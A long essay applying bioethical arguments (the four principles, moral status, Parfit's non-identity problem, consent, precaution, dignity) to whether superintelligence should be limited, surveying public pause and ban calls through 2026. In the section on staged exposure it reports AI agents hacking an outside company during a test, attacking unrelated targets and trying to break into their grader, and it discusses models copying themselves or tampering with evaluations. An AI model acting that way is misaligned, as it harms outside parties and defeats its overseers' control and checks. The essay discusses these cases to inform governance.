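# Should Machine Intelligence Be Limited? Bioethical Arguments and Claims about Human Survival

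## The question and the ideas it takes from bioethics

The debate over limiting machine intelligence is about whether societies should restrict the development of machines that could match or surpass human beings, and whether human beings will, and should, survive. Writers can agree on one question and disagree on the other. Some want strict limits because they expect machines to end the human species, while others expect the same outcome and welcome it. Still others doubt that this will happen but want limits to protect people whom AI already harms.

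Much of the argument is about superintelligence, a machine that greatly surpasses humans in nearly every cognitive ability. At the end of 2026, AI systems can finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more and can prove theorems that mathematicians had long failed to prove, though people still direct much of the work. The Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders warned that they "could be close to automating AI research".

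### Why bioethicists took it up

Bioethicists study moral problems in medicine and the life sciences. A computer is neither a patient nor an organism, but human survival was an early part of their subject. Potter (1970), in *Bioethics, the Science of Survival*, proposed the term "bioethics" for a discipline that would join biological knowledge to human values and show people what they must do to survive. He worked in a medical school, but he was thinking more about ecology and population than about patient care. *Existential Health Care Ethics* (Kellis, 2025) recounts that a narrower version, the "Georgetown model", appeared in the same year and dealt mostly with clinical practice and research. Physicians who campaigned against nuclear war in the following decades worked largely independently of both versions.

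The clinical version, unlike Potter's, gave the later debate a settled practice of judging research before it happens. In an abstract for The Center for the Study of Bioethics' *Book of Abstracts*, the bioethicist Arthur Caplan traces that practice to abuse. German experiments on prisoners in death camps led to the rule that subjects must volunteer. Later scandals, including the Tuskegee syphilis study in the United States, led to mandatory review by a committee before a study begins. Caplan does not think these rules suit a world facing threats to its survival, because they protect the individual subject and tolerate very little risk. He would let volunteers accept more danger and would give more weight to groups and future generations.

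Bioethicists had also argued for years about research that might change what human beings are, such as cloning, gene editing and enhancement, which uses technology to raise human capacities above the normal range rather than to treat disease. Some of them saw machine intelligence as a similar case with no rules. In The Hastings Center's *Should Pandora's Brain Be Regulated?*, Jonathan Moreno pointed out that a scientist who put human-derived neurons into a monkey embryo would face heavy regulation, because the experiment might accidentally produce a "smart" animal. When he wrote, an engineer trying to build a machine with general intelligence faced no regulation, though Moreno thought the engineer was far more likely to succeed.

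In May 2024 bioethicists met in Budva, Montenegro, for a conference on threats to human survival. The talks listed in The Center for the Study of Bioethics' *Existential Threats and Other Disasters* include "Human Extinction: Possibly Good?" by the philosopher Roger Crisp. The conference also produced an appeal to governments. According to *Preventing Existential Risks and Other Disasters* (Singer, Rakić and colleagues, 2025), the appeal lists a superintelligence "not aligned with our values" alongside bioterrorism and climate change as risks that governments don't take seriously enough.

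People can agree that survival matters but disagree about whose survival they mean. Kellis, who introduced an issue of the *AMA Journal of Ethics* on human extinction, wants health workers to join the debate partly to resist those who now lead it. He traces the study of existential risk to transhumanism, a movement that hopes to turn *Homo sapiens* into something better. He suspects that some transhumanists want to prevent catastrophe more for the sake of "superior" posthumans than for vulnerable people alive today. He concedes that some would call this an oversimplification of shifting views, but the ambiguity about whose survival matters is real.

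### Four principles for hard cases

In 1979 Tom Beauchamp and James Childress published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, and clinicians have used its four principles ever since. In *Principles of Bioethics*, McCormick explains them through ordinary hospital cases.

*Respect for autonomy* means letting a competent, informed person decide. A Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion that would save her life, and her physician accepts the decision after explaining that she may die. *Non-maleficence* is the duty not to harm people or expose them to careless or unreasonable risk. Surgery and a general anaesthetic carry some small danger for an otherwise healthy patient, so a surgeon needs a good reason to operate, such as an acutely infected appendix that may rupture. *Beneficence* is the duty to do good and to prevent harm. An emergency team treats an unconscious accident victim at once,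 presuming that any reasonable person would want treatment. *Justice* is fairness in distributing benefits and burdens. There are too few donor organs, and patients with similar needs in similar circumstances should have a similar chance of getting one.

None of the four principles outranks the others. Each states a prima facie duty, W. D. Ross's term for a duty that binds unless a weightier one conflicts with it, so decision-makers have to weigh conflicting duties case by case. Bernard Gert and his colleagues consider this a serious defect. They argue that every principle except non-maleficence merely reminds decision-makers what to think about, and that there is no agreed method for settling conflicts between principles.

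In a hospital the defect is tolerable, because the facts of the case and the patient's wishes often settle the matter. It is a bigger problem for machine intelligence. A person who wants to slow AI down can cite non-maleficence, and a person who wants to speed it up can cite beneficence and the diseases that AI might cure. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that can make pathogens more dangerous, argues that even if such work would benefit humanity on balance, it imposes risk on people who never agreed to bear it, so beneficence conflicts with autonomy. Eight billion people cannot sign a consent form as the appendix patient can, and most of those whom the decision about AI affects may not have been born.

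### Who counts, and what it is like to be them

The four principles guide how a physician treats a patient, but they do not settle who or what can be a patient. Philosophers use the idea of moral status to address that question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines a being as having moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. If there is a reason to spare a dog pain for its own sake, whatever the effect on its owner, the dog has moral status. Burning a precious painting may be wrong, but the wrong is to the people who value it. One explanation, given in the bioethics chapter *Moral Status*, is that paintings and cars have no interests, meaning that nothing can go well or badly for them.

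Many philosophers think that moral status comes in degrees. Full moral status, which most people grant to every human adult and infant, brings a very strong presumption against killing a being or experimenting on it, even to save several others. If a rescuer saves a woman before a rabbit, that alone does not show that she has higher moral status, since she may lose more by dying than the rabbit would. Similarly, a strong reason to save a person before a machine would not prove that the machine has no moral status.

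Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience. A being has it if there is something it is like to be that being. There is something it is like to have a burnt hand, but presumably nothing it is like to be a smoke detector, even though it responds to smoke. Phenomenal consciousness is different from intelligence, since a machine might outperform every human scientist and feel nothing, and a newborn baby feels a good deal before it can solve problems.

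Many people think consciousness gives a being interests, and therefore moral status, but this isn't part of either definition and has to be argued for. Some environmental philosophers ask whether trees, species and ecosystems have moral status too. Anyone who thinks machines could be worthy heirs to humanity, or victims of their makers, therefore needs to explain whether the machines would feel anything and whether feeling is what matters morally.

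### The non-identity problem

The moral status of existing beings is hard to settle. Decisions about the far future also affect which beings will exist, and this creates a puzzle that recurs throughout the debate about extinction. Parfit (1984) gives the best-known statement of it in *The Non-Identity Problem*.

Parfit starts from a fact about reproduction. Each person grew from one particular egg and one particular sperm. Had your parents conceived a child a month or more later than they did, that child would have been somebody else, and you would never have existed. Now suppose that a community must choose between conserving its natural resources and depleting them. Depletion makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse for many centuries after that. But the policy also alters whom people marry and when they conceive, and the alterations spread. After a century or two, Parfit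 argues, nobody alive would have been born under the other policy. (He asks how many people today could claim that they would have been born even without railways and motor cars.)

In an example with invented numbers, any quality of life above zero makes a life worth living. People in a distant century would have a quality of life of 80 under Conservation, while a wholly different set of people would have 40 under Depletion. The people at 40 cannot complain that they might have had 80, because they would not have existed under Conservation. The people who would have had 80 never exist if Depletion is chosen, so they cannot complain either. Choosing Depletion therefore greatly lowers the quality of life but is worse for no one who ever lives.

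People who hold a *person-affecting view* think an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist. Parfit's phrase for this is "what is bad must be bad for someone". They have no objection to Depletion, at least on the facts as Parfit sets them out. A few philosophers accept that result, but Parfit found it very implausible and took the case as a reason to give up the view. On an *impersonal view*, an outcome can be worse because it contains less value, even if it is worse for no one, so the world with people at 40 is worse than the world with people at 80.

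Parfit uses a medical example to test how much it matters who the victims are. A health service can afford only one of two screening programmes. The first would find pregnant women with a condition that handicaps the child they are carrying, and treat it. The second would find women with an untreatable condition that passes within two months, and advise them to wait before conceiving. Each programme would mean 1,000 fewer handicapped births a year, and the handicap leaves a life well worth living. If the service cancels the first programme, 1,000 children a year will have a handicap that doctors could have cured. If it cancels the second, 1,000 children a year will also be born with the handicap, but they would not otherwise have existed, so the cancellation is not worse for any of them. Parfit judged the two programmes equally worthwhile. Someone with person-affecting sympathies will feel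 that the first has a stronger claim because it helps particular children, and Parfit admitted that he knew people who thought so.

Appealing to rights does not resolve the puzzle. Parfit recalls a man who wrote angrily to *The Times* after a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. The man's mother was 14 when he was born, and his early years were hard, but he was glad to be alive. Parfit argues that if the man had a right to a better start, he could waive it.

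The impersonal view also has a problem. In its simplest form, the total view, the better outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing. Jan Narveson had objected that morality favours "making people happy" and is neutral about "making happy people", but the total view requires both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that the total view can rank a population whose lives are all very good below a much larger one in which everybody, including the original people, has a life barely worth living. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. He looked for a principle that would avoid it and also solve the nonidentity problem. He called this principle Theory X, but did not find it.

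The lesson of Depletion does not automatically apply to human extinction. The simplest principle that condemns Depletion compares two futures with the *same number* of people and prefers the one in which they live better. With extinction, the choice is between some people and none. One can consistently believe that any future people should live well and that nothing requires there to be future people. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) take roughly this position in *AI and the falling sky* when they deny that AI could wrong people by preventing their existence. A defender of the impersonal view can accept this, since on that view an outcome may be worse without wronging anybody.

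### Three outcomes

Warnings about the end of humanity often run together three things that these ideas pull apart.

Machines might kill everyone. On nearly every moral view, this would be wrong for the familiar reasons that billions of people would die early and would not have consented.

Humanity might instead die out without violence. For example, people might come to prefer artificial companions to children, or become convinced that they should leave the world to better minds, until the last generation grew old and died. If everyone chose freely and the last people did not suffer, a person-affecting view gives little reason to object. On the total view, the loss could be enormous because it includes all the good lives that might have followed. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, marks this difference by separating Going Extinct, the process that happens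 to people, from Being Extinct, the condition afterwards.

Humans might also survive without control over their future, or without much purpose in it. *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (The Nation Thailand, 2025) reported that the more than 800 public figures who called for a halt to superintelligence in October 2025 listed lost freedom and dignity and the erosion of human control among its dangers. People who lived through such a change could say that it had made them worse off, but their descendants might not be able to. People born centuries later into comfortable dependence on machines would owe their existence to the history that produced that dependence, so if their lives were worth living, they would be in the same position as the people in the Depletion case. An objection on their behalf has to come from an impersonal view, or from an idea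 of dignity or freedom that does not depend on their being worse off.

The word "extinction" fits the first two outcomes but not the third. Jecker and colleagues use the broader term "existential risk", adopting a definition from Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković that covers both the extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" and a permanent, drastic fall in its quality of life. This definition might not cover every case of human extinction, however, because an intelligent machine built on Earth might itself count as such life. If machines killed every human being and flourished afterwards, the definition, read literally, might not apply.

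### Six positions, four disagreements

Six positions have developed around these ideas. One group of writers would limit machine intelligence as governments limit dangerous biological research. A second would limit it to protect human dignity or human nature, and a third to avoid creating minds that suffer. A fourth group opposes these limits and would press ahead, arguing that each year of delay means deaths that AI could prevent. A fifth criticizes the whole argument about extinction and wants attention to go first to the harms that AI does now. A sixth would create artificial successors that would continue after humans and preserve some of what is valuable in them, either as a duty or as a fallback. The roboticist Hans Moravec was predicting such successors in the 1980s.

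These camps disagree on four questions. Would human extinction be bad for any reason beyond the deaths it involved? Is preferring human beings to other minds a prejudice, like racism, or a loyalty that needs no justification? How well does the present evidence support the claims about survival, on which much of the case for urgency depends? And if limits are right, would they last, given how many laboratories and governments would have to follow them?

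## Limit it as dangerous biological research is limited

Biologists usually need permission to run a dangerous experiment, and many people who want to limit machine intelligence think its builders should need permission too. They make three arguments. The first compares AI research with biological research that already faces review. The second appeals to the consent of the people who would bear the risk, and the third to the idea that society should act before it has proof of a coming catastrophe. The arguments lead to different policies, so it matters which of them are sound.

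### Parity with the laboratory

Jonathan Moreno's comparison between the engineer and the scientist with the monkey embryo can be turned into an argument with three premises:

1. Research that might produce a being with something like human intelligence, even by accident, needs outside review before it starts.
2. Work toward general machine intelligence might produce such a being, and is likelier to do so than putting human neurons into a primate embryo.
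3. Nothing about silicon makes the review less necessary.
4. So work toward general machine intelligence needs outside review before it starts.

Moreno knew the biological rules well because in 2005 he had co-chaired the US National Academies committee whose guidelines advised against putting human embryonic stem cells into early primate embryos. In support of the second premise, he points out in his essay for The Hastings Center that an animal's skull is the wrong shape for a human brain. Mice with human neural cells do not necessarily become smarter, and mice with modified genes improve only within the range of a mouse. A computer has no such limit, and Moreno thought that a machine with human intelligence could write software that no human programmer could, and so would overtake its makers at once.

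That was a forecast when the Hastings Center essay first appeared in May 2019, and it is easier to believe now. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. Dario Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, so he sees this work firsthand, but he also has a commercial interest in how people regard it.

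The third premise is weaker. People worry about the monkey experiment partly for the monkey's sake, since it might acquire a higher moral status while still living in a cage, and partly because mixing species disturbs them. Nobody fears that the monkey will take over. If those are the reasons for the rules, parity supports reviewing AI research for the machine's sake, whereas Moreno's argument is about what the machine would mean for human beings.

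Research that makes pathogens more dangerous is a closer match to machine intelligence than embryo research is, because the worry is an accident that harms people far outside the laboratory. The parity argument only requires us to treat like cases alike, so someone who finds the embryo rules excessive could satisfy it by relaxing them. This is less of a problem here, because few people would find the rules for dangerous viruses excessive.

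### What a drug-style review would ask

Moreno's own proposal is brief and tentative. He writes that the industry should perhaps have standards like the pre-review of drug trials, so that companies must assess the implications before they take critical steps. He also asks whether an agency like the US Consumer Product Safety Commission should verify that they do. He doesn't say what the review would contain, but drug trials are a possible model.

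*Risk assessment comes first.* Before giving a new drug to people, its developer tests it on cells and animals and submits the results. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration then has 30 days to forbid the trial before it can start, and an ethics committee must also approve it. Before a large training run, an AI company would make a similar submission describing what it expects the model to do, how earlier models behaved, what harm the new one could cause and what would contain it.

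AI has no good equivalent of the laboratory animal. Smaller models come closest, but they may lack the abilities that make a larger model dangerous. Amodei compares studying the alignment risks of 2023's models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks current models are far more informative, which makes a prior assessment more feasible than it was when Moreno wrote.

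*Exposure then grows in stages.* An early drug trial may involve a few dozen healthy volunteers, and only later trials involve thousands of patients. Even the first stage needs care. In London in 2006, doctors gave six volunteers an antibody called TGN1412 at intervals of about ten minutes. Although the dose was one five-hundredth of what had seemed safe in animals, all six men suffered organ failure. An expert group later advised leaving enough time between volunteers to see how the first one reacts. Developers might similarly run an AI on a sealed computer first, then let a few outsiders test it, then give it limited internet access, and finally release it to the public.

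A sealed first stage is hard to guarantee. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Amodei describes them attacking targets unrelated to their task and trying to break into the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt, but the test affected people outside it before any release. This is a good reason to review a system before its developers build it. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) therefore asks for licences both before development and before release. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has organized several of the public calls for restriction.

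*Stopping rules belong in the plan.* Investigators decide in advance what results would end a trial, because they may find it hard to stop once they have invested years in it. In 1989 an American trial ended treatment with two drugs that physicians had been prescribing for irregular heartbeat, because patients taking them were dying more often than patients on a placebo. An AI developer could commit to halting a training run if the model tried to copy itself or tamper with its evaluation. But while halting a drug trial ends patients' exposure to the drug, a copied model can keep running after its developer halts training. Moreno warned that by then "a recall may be beside the point".

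*Independent monitors watch the results.* In large drug trials, a board of outside experts reviews the accumulating data, which the investigators often cannot see, and advises whether to continue. Amodei proposes a similar role for what he calls embedded evaluators, outsiders with an employee's access who would check a company's safety practices and training processes. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they would have offices, badges and company laptops, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to the idea. This would be an improvement on testing a finished product. However, a drug trial's monitors are backed by a regulator that can order a halt, and evaluators who can only report what they find may be unable to prevent a disaster they foresee.

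### Consent to a risk that falls on everyone

The parity argument would be satisfied by a good review. The argument from consent asks for more:

1. Researchers may not impose a serious risk on people who have not agreed to it.
2. Building superintelligence, given what anyone now knows about controlling it, would impose a serious risk on everyone alive.
3. Everyone alive has not agreed to it.
4. So nobody may build superintelligence now.

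The first premise comes from the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which begins by requiring the subject's voluntary consent. Campaigners against superintelligence use the same idea. In the press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) quotes Aguirre's complaint that nobody developing these systems "has been asking humanity if this is OK".

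However, the first premise is far too strong as a general rule about risk. Drivers endanger pedestrians who never agreed to the risk, airlines fly over houses, and power stations pollute the air their neighbours breathe. If each person could veto every serious risk created by other people's activities, hardly any activity could continue. Research ethics doesn't give the public such a veto either. It protects the subjects of an experiment, and US rules bar review boards from counting the possible long-range effects of applying the resulting knowledge as risks of the research. A committee following those rules might approve a study in which volunteers chat with a dangerous model without considering what the model could do to everyone else.

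A defender could reply that AI users, and everyone else who lives with the results, are now subjects in an experiment. But the special rule for subjects exists because a researcher uses a subject's body to learn something and could leave that person out. Nobody can be excluded from the effects of superintelligence, so nobody can arrange for only willing people to take part.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offers a more plausible rule, that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic roughly qualifies. Pedestrians benefit from ambulances and deliveries, many of them also drive, legislatures set the speed limits, and insurers compensate the injured. Superintelligence might also bring everyone large benefits, but a few companies currently decide how much risk to take, and nobody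 would be left to compensate if it caused human extinction.

If Hansson's rule replaces the first premise, the conclusion becomes that a company may take this risk only with the approval of institutions answerable to the people at risk. Medicine has a limited precedent. Since 1996, American regulators have allowed some emergency trials on patients who cannot consent, provided that investigators first consult the community. However, those patients are already in mortal danger, and the treatment must offer them a prospect of direct benefit. A healthy 20-year-old is not in that position with respect to superintelligence, though a patient dying of a disease it might cure perhaps is, and that patient would be entitled to ask who consented to the delay.

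Extinction also raises a concern beyond consent. Suppose that building a superintelligence had a one in a thousand chance of killing everybody. Each person's risk would be smaller than an American's lifetime risk of dying in a road accident, which is roughly one in a hundred. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths would be eight million, but in fact either everyone would die or no one would. Anyone who thinks this gamble is much worse than traffic must be counting something besides the risk to each individual, such as the loss of everyone at once or of the generations that would have followed.

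### Precaution

Precaution is a better fit for a danger of that kind. The argument goes:

1. If an activity threatens a catastrophe that nobody could reverse, society should restrain it without waiting for proof that the catastrophe will happen.
2. The race to build superintelligence threatens such a catastrophe.
3. Restraining it does not threaten a comparable one.
4. So society should restrain it now.

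The first premise is a version of the precautionary principle, which comes in weak and strong forms. Governments adopted a weak form in the Rio Declaration of 1992. They agreed that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures, but they left everything else to judgement. In 1998, a meeting of scientists and environmentalists at Wingspread, Wisconsin, produced a strong form. It calls for precautionary measures even where the link between cause and effect is not fully established, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. Applied to AI, the weak form lets a government impose restrictions before anyone has shown that AI will kill people, while the strong form requires AI companies to show that it won't before they go ahead.

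The philosopher Hans Jonas gave precaution a moral basis in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. He argued that earlier ethics dealt with people near one another and with short-lived effects, and was therefore inadequate for modern technology. His new imperative was to act only in ways compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life" on Earth. Because that life must be "genuine", the imperative also rules out a future in which people survive as the contented dependants of machines.

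Jonas also argued that when predictions conflict and the stakes are this high, the prophecy of doom should carry more weight than the prophecy of bliss. He held that a person may gamble with his own life, but nobody may stake the existence of humanity on a hope of improving it. He made one exception for a statesman, who might risk everything to save his people from destruction, though never to make them better off. On this view, the promise of abundance cannot justify a gamble on superintelligence, but a claim that humanity will perish without it might.

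Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, proposed the most sweeping limits in his April 2000 *Wired* essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a self-copying machine or organism can spread, and a small group might make one without rare materials or a large factory. Joy called for "relinquishment", which meant giving up the technologies that are too dangerous and limiting the pursuit of the knowledge behind them. He was encouraged by the American decision to give up biological weapons, and he wanted scientists to swear something like the Hippocratic oath. Relinquishment has no set end, unlike a moratorium. It is also very broad, since much of the genetics Joy feared is also the basis of new medicine.

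The best-known objection to the precautionary principle comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that its strong form forbids everything, including precautions. Restricting AI is also dangerous. People may die of diseases that faster AI development would have cured, and Amodei warns that if careful companies don't build the technology, authoritarian powers may end up with it. If anyone who proposes a course of action must prove it safe, people who propose a ban must do so too, and nobody can prove that a restriction is safe.

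The objection refutes any version of the principle that covers only one side's dangers, but it does not refute a narrower version. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, borrowing from John Rawls, would choose the option with the least bad worst case only when certain conditions hold: nobody has reliable probabilities, the cautious option secures an acceptable result, people care relatively little about gaining more than that, and the other options could end in something unacceptable. Those conditions do not rule out every option at once. A ban that lasts ten years and causes many deaths is terrible, but a later generation can lift it, whereas extinction is permanent.

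Whether the conditions hold for AI is debatable. Someone with a fatal illness cares a lot about the gains above the minimum. The comparison also changes if a ban would probably lead to a permanent dictatorship or leave humanity exposed to another disaster that AI could have prevented. I therefore think the third premise is true of some restrictions and false of others. It is most plausible for a ban that ends when the danger does, and least plausible for Joy's.

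Waiting must also reduce the risk. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if companies go ahead now, *q* the chance if they wait, *L* the loss from a catastrophe and *D* the loss from waiting. Waiting is better on an ordinary calculation when (*p* − *q*) × *L* is greater than *D*. A supporter of precaution may doubt that anyone knows these numbers, but still needs a reason to think that *q* is lower than *p*. Amodei thinks the pause some people wanted in 2023 "made little sense back then", because there was little to study in the time gained. He now thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment.

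### What the public calls have asked for

Amodei is referring to the pause proposed in the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with more than 31,000 signatures. Its signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that this did not mean stopping all AI research or withdrawing products already on the market.

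All three arguments appear in the letter. It makes the parity argument in a footnote, which lists human cloning, changes to the human germline and gain-of-function research among the technologies that society has already paused. On consent, the signatories objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". On precaution, they wanted developers to agree on protocols that would make their systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". They support that standard by citing a weaker one, an international principle that AI should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk". Surgery can usually meet the weaker standard, even though it might never be safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

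Two months later the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a different kind of statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gives the full text, a single sentence that lists reducing the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It contains no request to stop any work, so signatories could keep training larger models.

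The Statement on Superintelligence was much more demanding. It launched on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports going ahead. The organizers define superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, a lower bar than greatly surpassing them at nearly everything. The first condition puts the burden of proof on the builders, as strong precaution does, and the second is an attempt to obtain something like consent.

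Neither condition comes with a way to tell when it has been met. It is unclear how many dissenting scientists would prevent a consensus, or which public has to agree. The organizers published a poll alongside the statement, and Hardin reports that 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the present unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president at the time, concluded that 95% "don't want a race to superintelligence", but the poll doesn't show this, since a person can dislike the absence of rules and still want to win the race. The poll also couldn't establish consent outside the United States, because Americans cannot consent on behalf of anyone else.

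Even the signatories disagree about whether the statement calls for a ban. One of them, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause proposed in 2023. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The text can be read either way, because it sets a safety standard if its conditions are achievable but otherwise amounts to the relinquishment Joy proposed.

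The Pro-Human AI Declaration renewed the demand for a prohibition. Hardin (2026) announced it that March in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, on behalf of a coalition including faith groups and labour unions. The declaration's text, in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, repeats both conditions. It is also closer to Moreno than the earlier statements are, because it requires that highly autonomous systems that may be hard to control be reviewed before development by overseers with real authority to prohibit them.

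Most other calls in 2026 have been about speed. In July, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools that would make a slowdown possible, since no company or country wants to slow down alone. They did not ask for the slowdown itself. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that by September the four biggest AI laboratories had all endorsed a slower pace. Amodei adds that pacing does not mean halting training. Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a campaign led by popular video creators, calls for a global slowdown through international agreements and backs the demand that nobody build smarter-than-human AI until scientists and the public agree.

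Governments have mostly asked for testing. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), signed by leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission, calls for mandatory tests before deployment and for independent evaluation. It also proposes exploring an international institution that could convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds, but it does not yet set a rule for when development must stop. Neither the United States nor China signed, and Aguirre notes that President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI that same week. In November six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which commits them to a common framework for evaluating advanced models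 and to independent evaluation overseen by national authorities. This is much of what Moreno wanted, but it falls well short of the prohibition that the stronger forms of the consent and precaution arguments would require.

### Medicine has doctors

*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) gives a reason to doubt the whole analogy. At least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, many of them close to the four principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argued that the principles work in medicine because norms and institutions support them, and that AI development lacks this support.

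A physician and a patient share an aim, the patient's health, and the physician has a fiduciary duty, a legal and professional obligation to put the patient's interests first. An AI company owes its main fiduciary duty to its shareholders. Medicine also has a long professional history and an established idea of what a good doctor does. It has ethics committees, licensing boards and precedents for applying principles such as beneficence to particular cases, and a doctor who breaks the rules may lose the right to practise. AI developers come from many professions, work in large teams on systems that no single person fully understands, and may never meet anyone they have harmed.

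Mittelstadt's argument is strong against voluntary codes. If a company promises to respect human dignity, nobody has to agree on what that requires until keeping the promise becomes expensive. He calls such terms "essentially contested". The phrase "safely and controllably" is open to the same objection, as the disagreement between Russell and his fellow signatory shows.

The argument is much weaker against restriction by law. Outsiders imposed many of the duties that govern medical research because the profession's own rules had failed. Professional tradition prevented neither the German experiments on prisoners nor the Tuskegee study, which went on for 40 years until the press exposed it in 1972. Congress passed the National Research Act two years later. If AI developers have even less reason to put the public first, they need outside review more than doctors did. Mittelstadt himself allows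 for this when he says that a principled approach could count as a success if it led to a unified regulatory framework with clear fiduciary duties to users and to the people whose data the systems use.

His point about methods is harder to answer. Drug regulators can refuse a drug because they know roughly what a dangerous one looks like in a trial, which they learned from decades of trials, some of which went badly. An AI regulator would have to decide what evidence shows that a system more capable than its examiners is under control, and there is no agreement on that yet. The regulator could let the work continue under a weak precautionary rule while researchers looked for an answer, but a strong rule would require the work to wait until they found one.

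## Limit it to protect human dignity and human nature

If a regulator could show that a superintelligence was under control, the safety arguments for limiting it would lose most of their force, but some people would still object. They think certain technologies degrade human beings even when nobody gets hurt, and they developed their reasons in the disputes over cloning and genetic enhancement. Of the four best-known writers, Leon Kass and Michael Sandel made their case without discussing machine intelligence, Jürgen Habermas mentioned it in passing, and Francis Fukuyama gave it a few pages. Their arguments therefore need adapting before anyone can use them against AI, and some of them don't fit it well.

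### Repugnance

In 1997, scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult ewe. Kass (1998) argued in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* that the law should ban human cloning. Kass trained as a physician and biochemist and later chaired President George W. Bush's bioethics council. He noticed that people called human cloning revolting but often couldn't explain why, and he thought this was to their credit.

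Kass admitted that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once disgusted them. But in crucial cases, he considered repugnance "the emotional expression of deep wisdom". His main comparison was consensual incest between a father and daughter. Most people are sure it is wrong, and they would distrust anyone who explained why purely in terms of the genetic risks of inbreeding.

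Kass also gave reasons for opposing cloning. He argued that a cloned child would have the genotype of someone who had already lived, and that people would always compare her with that person. In his view, cloning would also turn having children into manufacturing them, and even kind parents would exercise a form of despotism over a child if they chose her entire genetic makeup. Kass criticized other bioethicists for missing these problems, and wrote that by attending only to compassion, regulation and autonomy, they had turned the big questions into "pretty thin gruel".

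The critic Adam Kirsch, in a 2023 book about people who look forward to the end of humanity, objected that interracial relationships and homosexuality once seemed repugnant too. The political scientist Charles Rubin defended Kass in a review of that book, The New Atlantis' *Humanity Does Not Strike Back*. Rubin argued that Kass never held that all repugnance is wise, and that he treated it as "a spark for rational discussion". That reading is too mild, because Kass also wrote that widespread horror is prima facie evidence of a violation, and that the whole burden of argument falls on whoever wants to dismiss it. Opponents of interracial marriage could have claimed the same presumption when most of their neighbours shared their horror. If repugnance only starts a discussion, it is harmless, but then the case depends on Kass's other reasons.

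Those reasons do little to justify repugnance toward machines. An AI has no lineage to confuse, and manufacture can't degrade something that nobody was ever going to beget. Repugnance is also an unreliable guide here, since many people who recoil from a cloned child are happy to chat with a machine. A follower of Kass could reply that such people have "forgotten how to shudder", but then nobody can rely on their repugnance to find out what is wrong.

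Kass's account of parenthood can be used against the idea that intelligent machines are humanity's children. He holds that in having a child, parents say yes to their own "demise" and "replacement" and hope that their children will surpass them in goodness and happiness. Moravec appealed to the same feeling when he called future robots our "mind children". On Kass's account the comparison fails, because a child is an unbidden surprise who unites two lineages, while a robot is the result of somebody's project. Kass did not draw this conclusion himself. In *Preventing a Brave New World*, where he urged Congress to ban cloning, he feared a "post-human" future brought about by biotechnology.

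### Designed persons, gifts and a shared essence

Habermas, a German philosopher who argued without religious premises, reached a similar conclusion about genetic design in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001). He argued that people in a liberal society must be able to see themselves as the authors of their own lives and as one another's equals. A girl whose parents push her into music can later argue with them and give it up. If they chose her genes for music, she can still give it up, but she cannot dispute their decision in the same way, because their intention is part of her body. Her parents have designed her, and nothing they or she does later can make that relation mutual. Habermas exempted treatment for serious disease because parents may presume that the child would agree to it.

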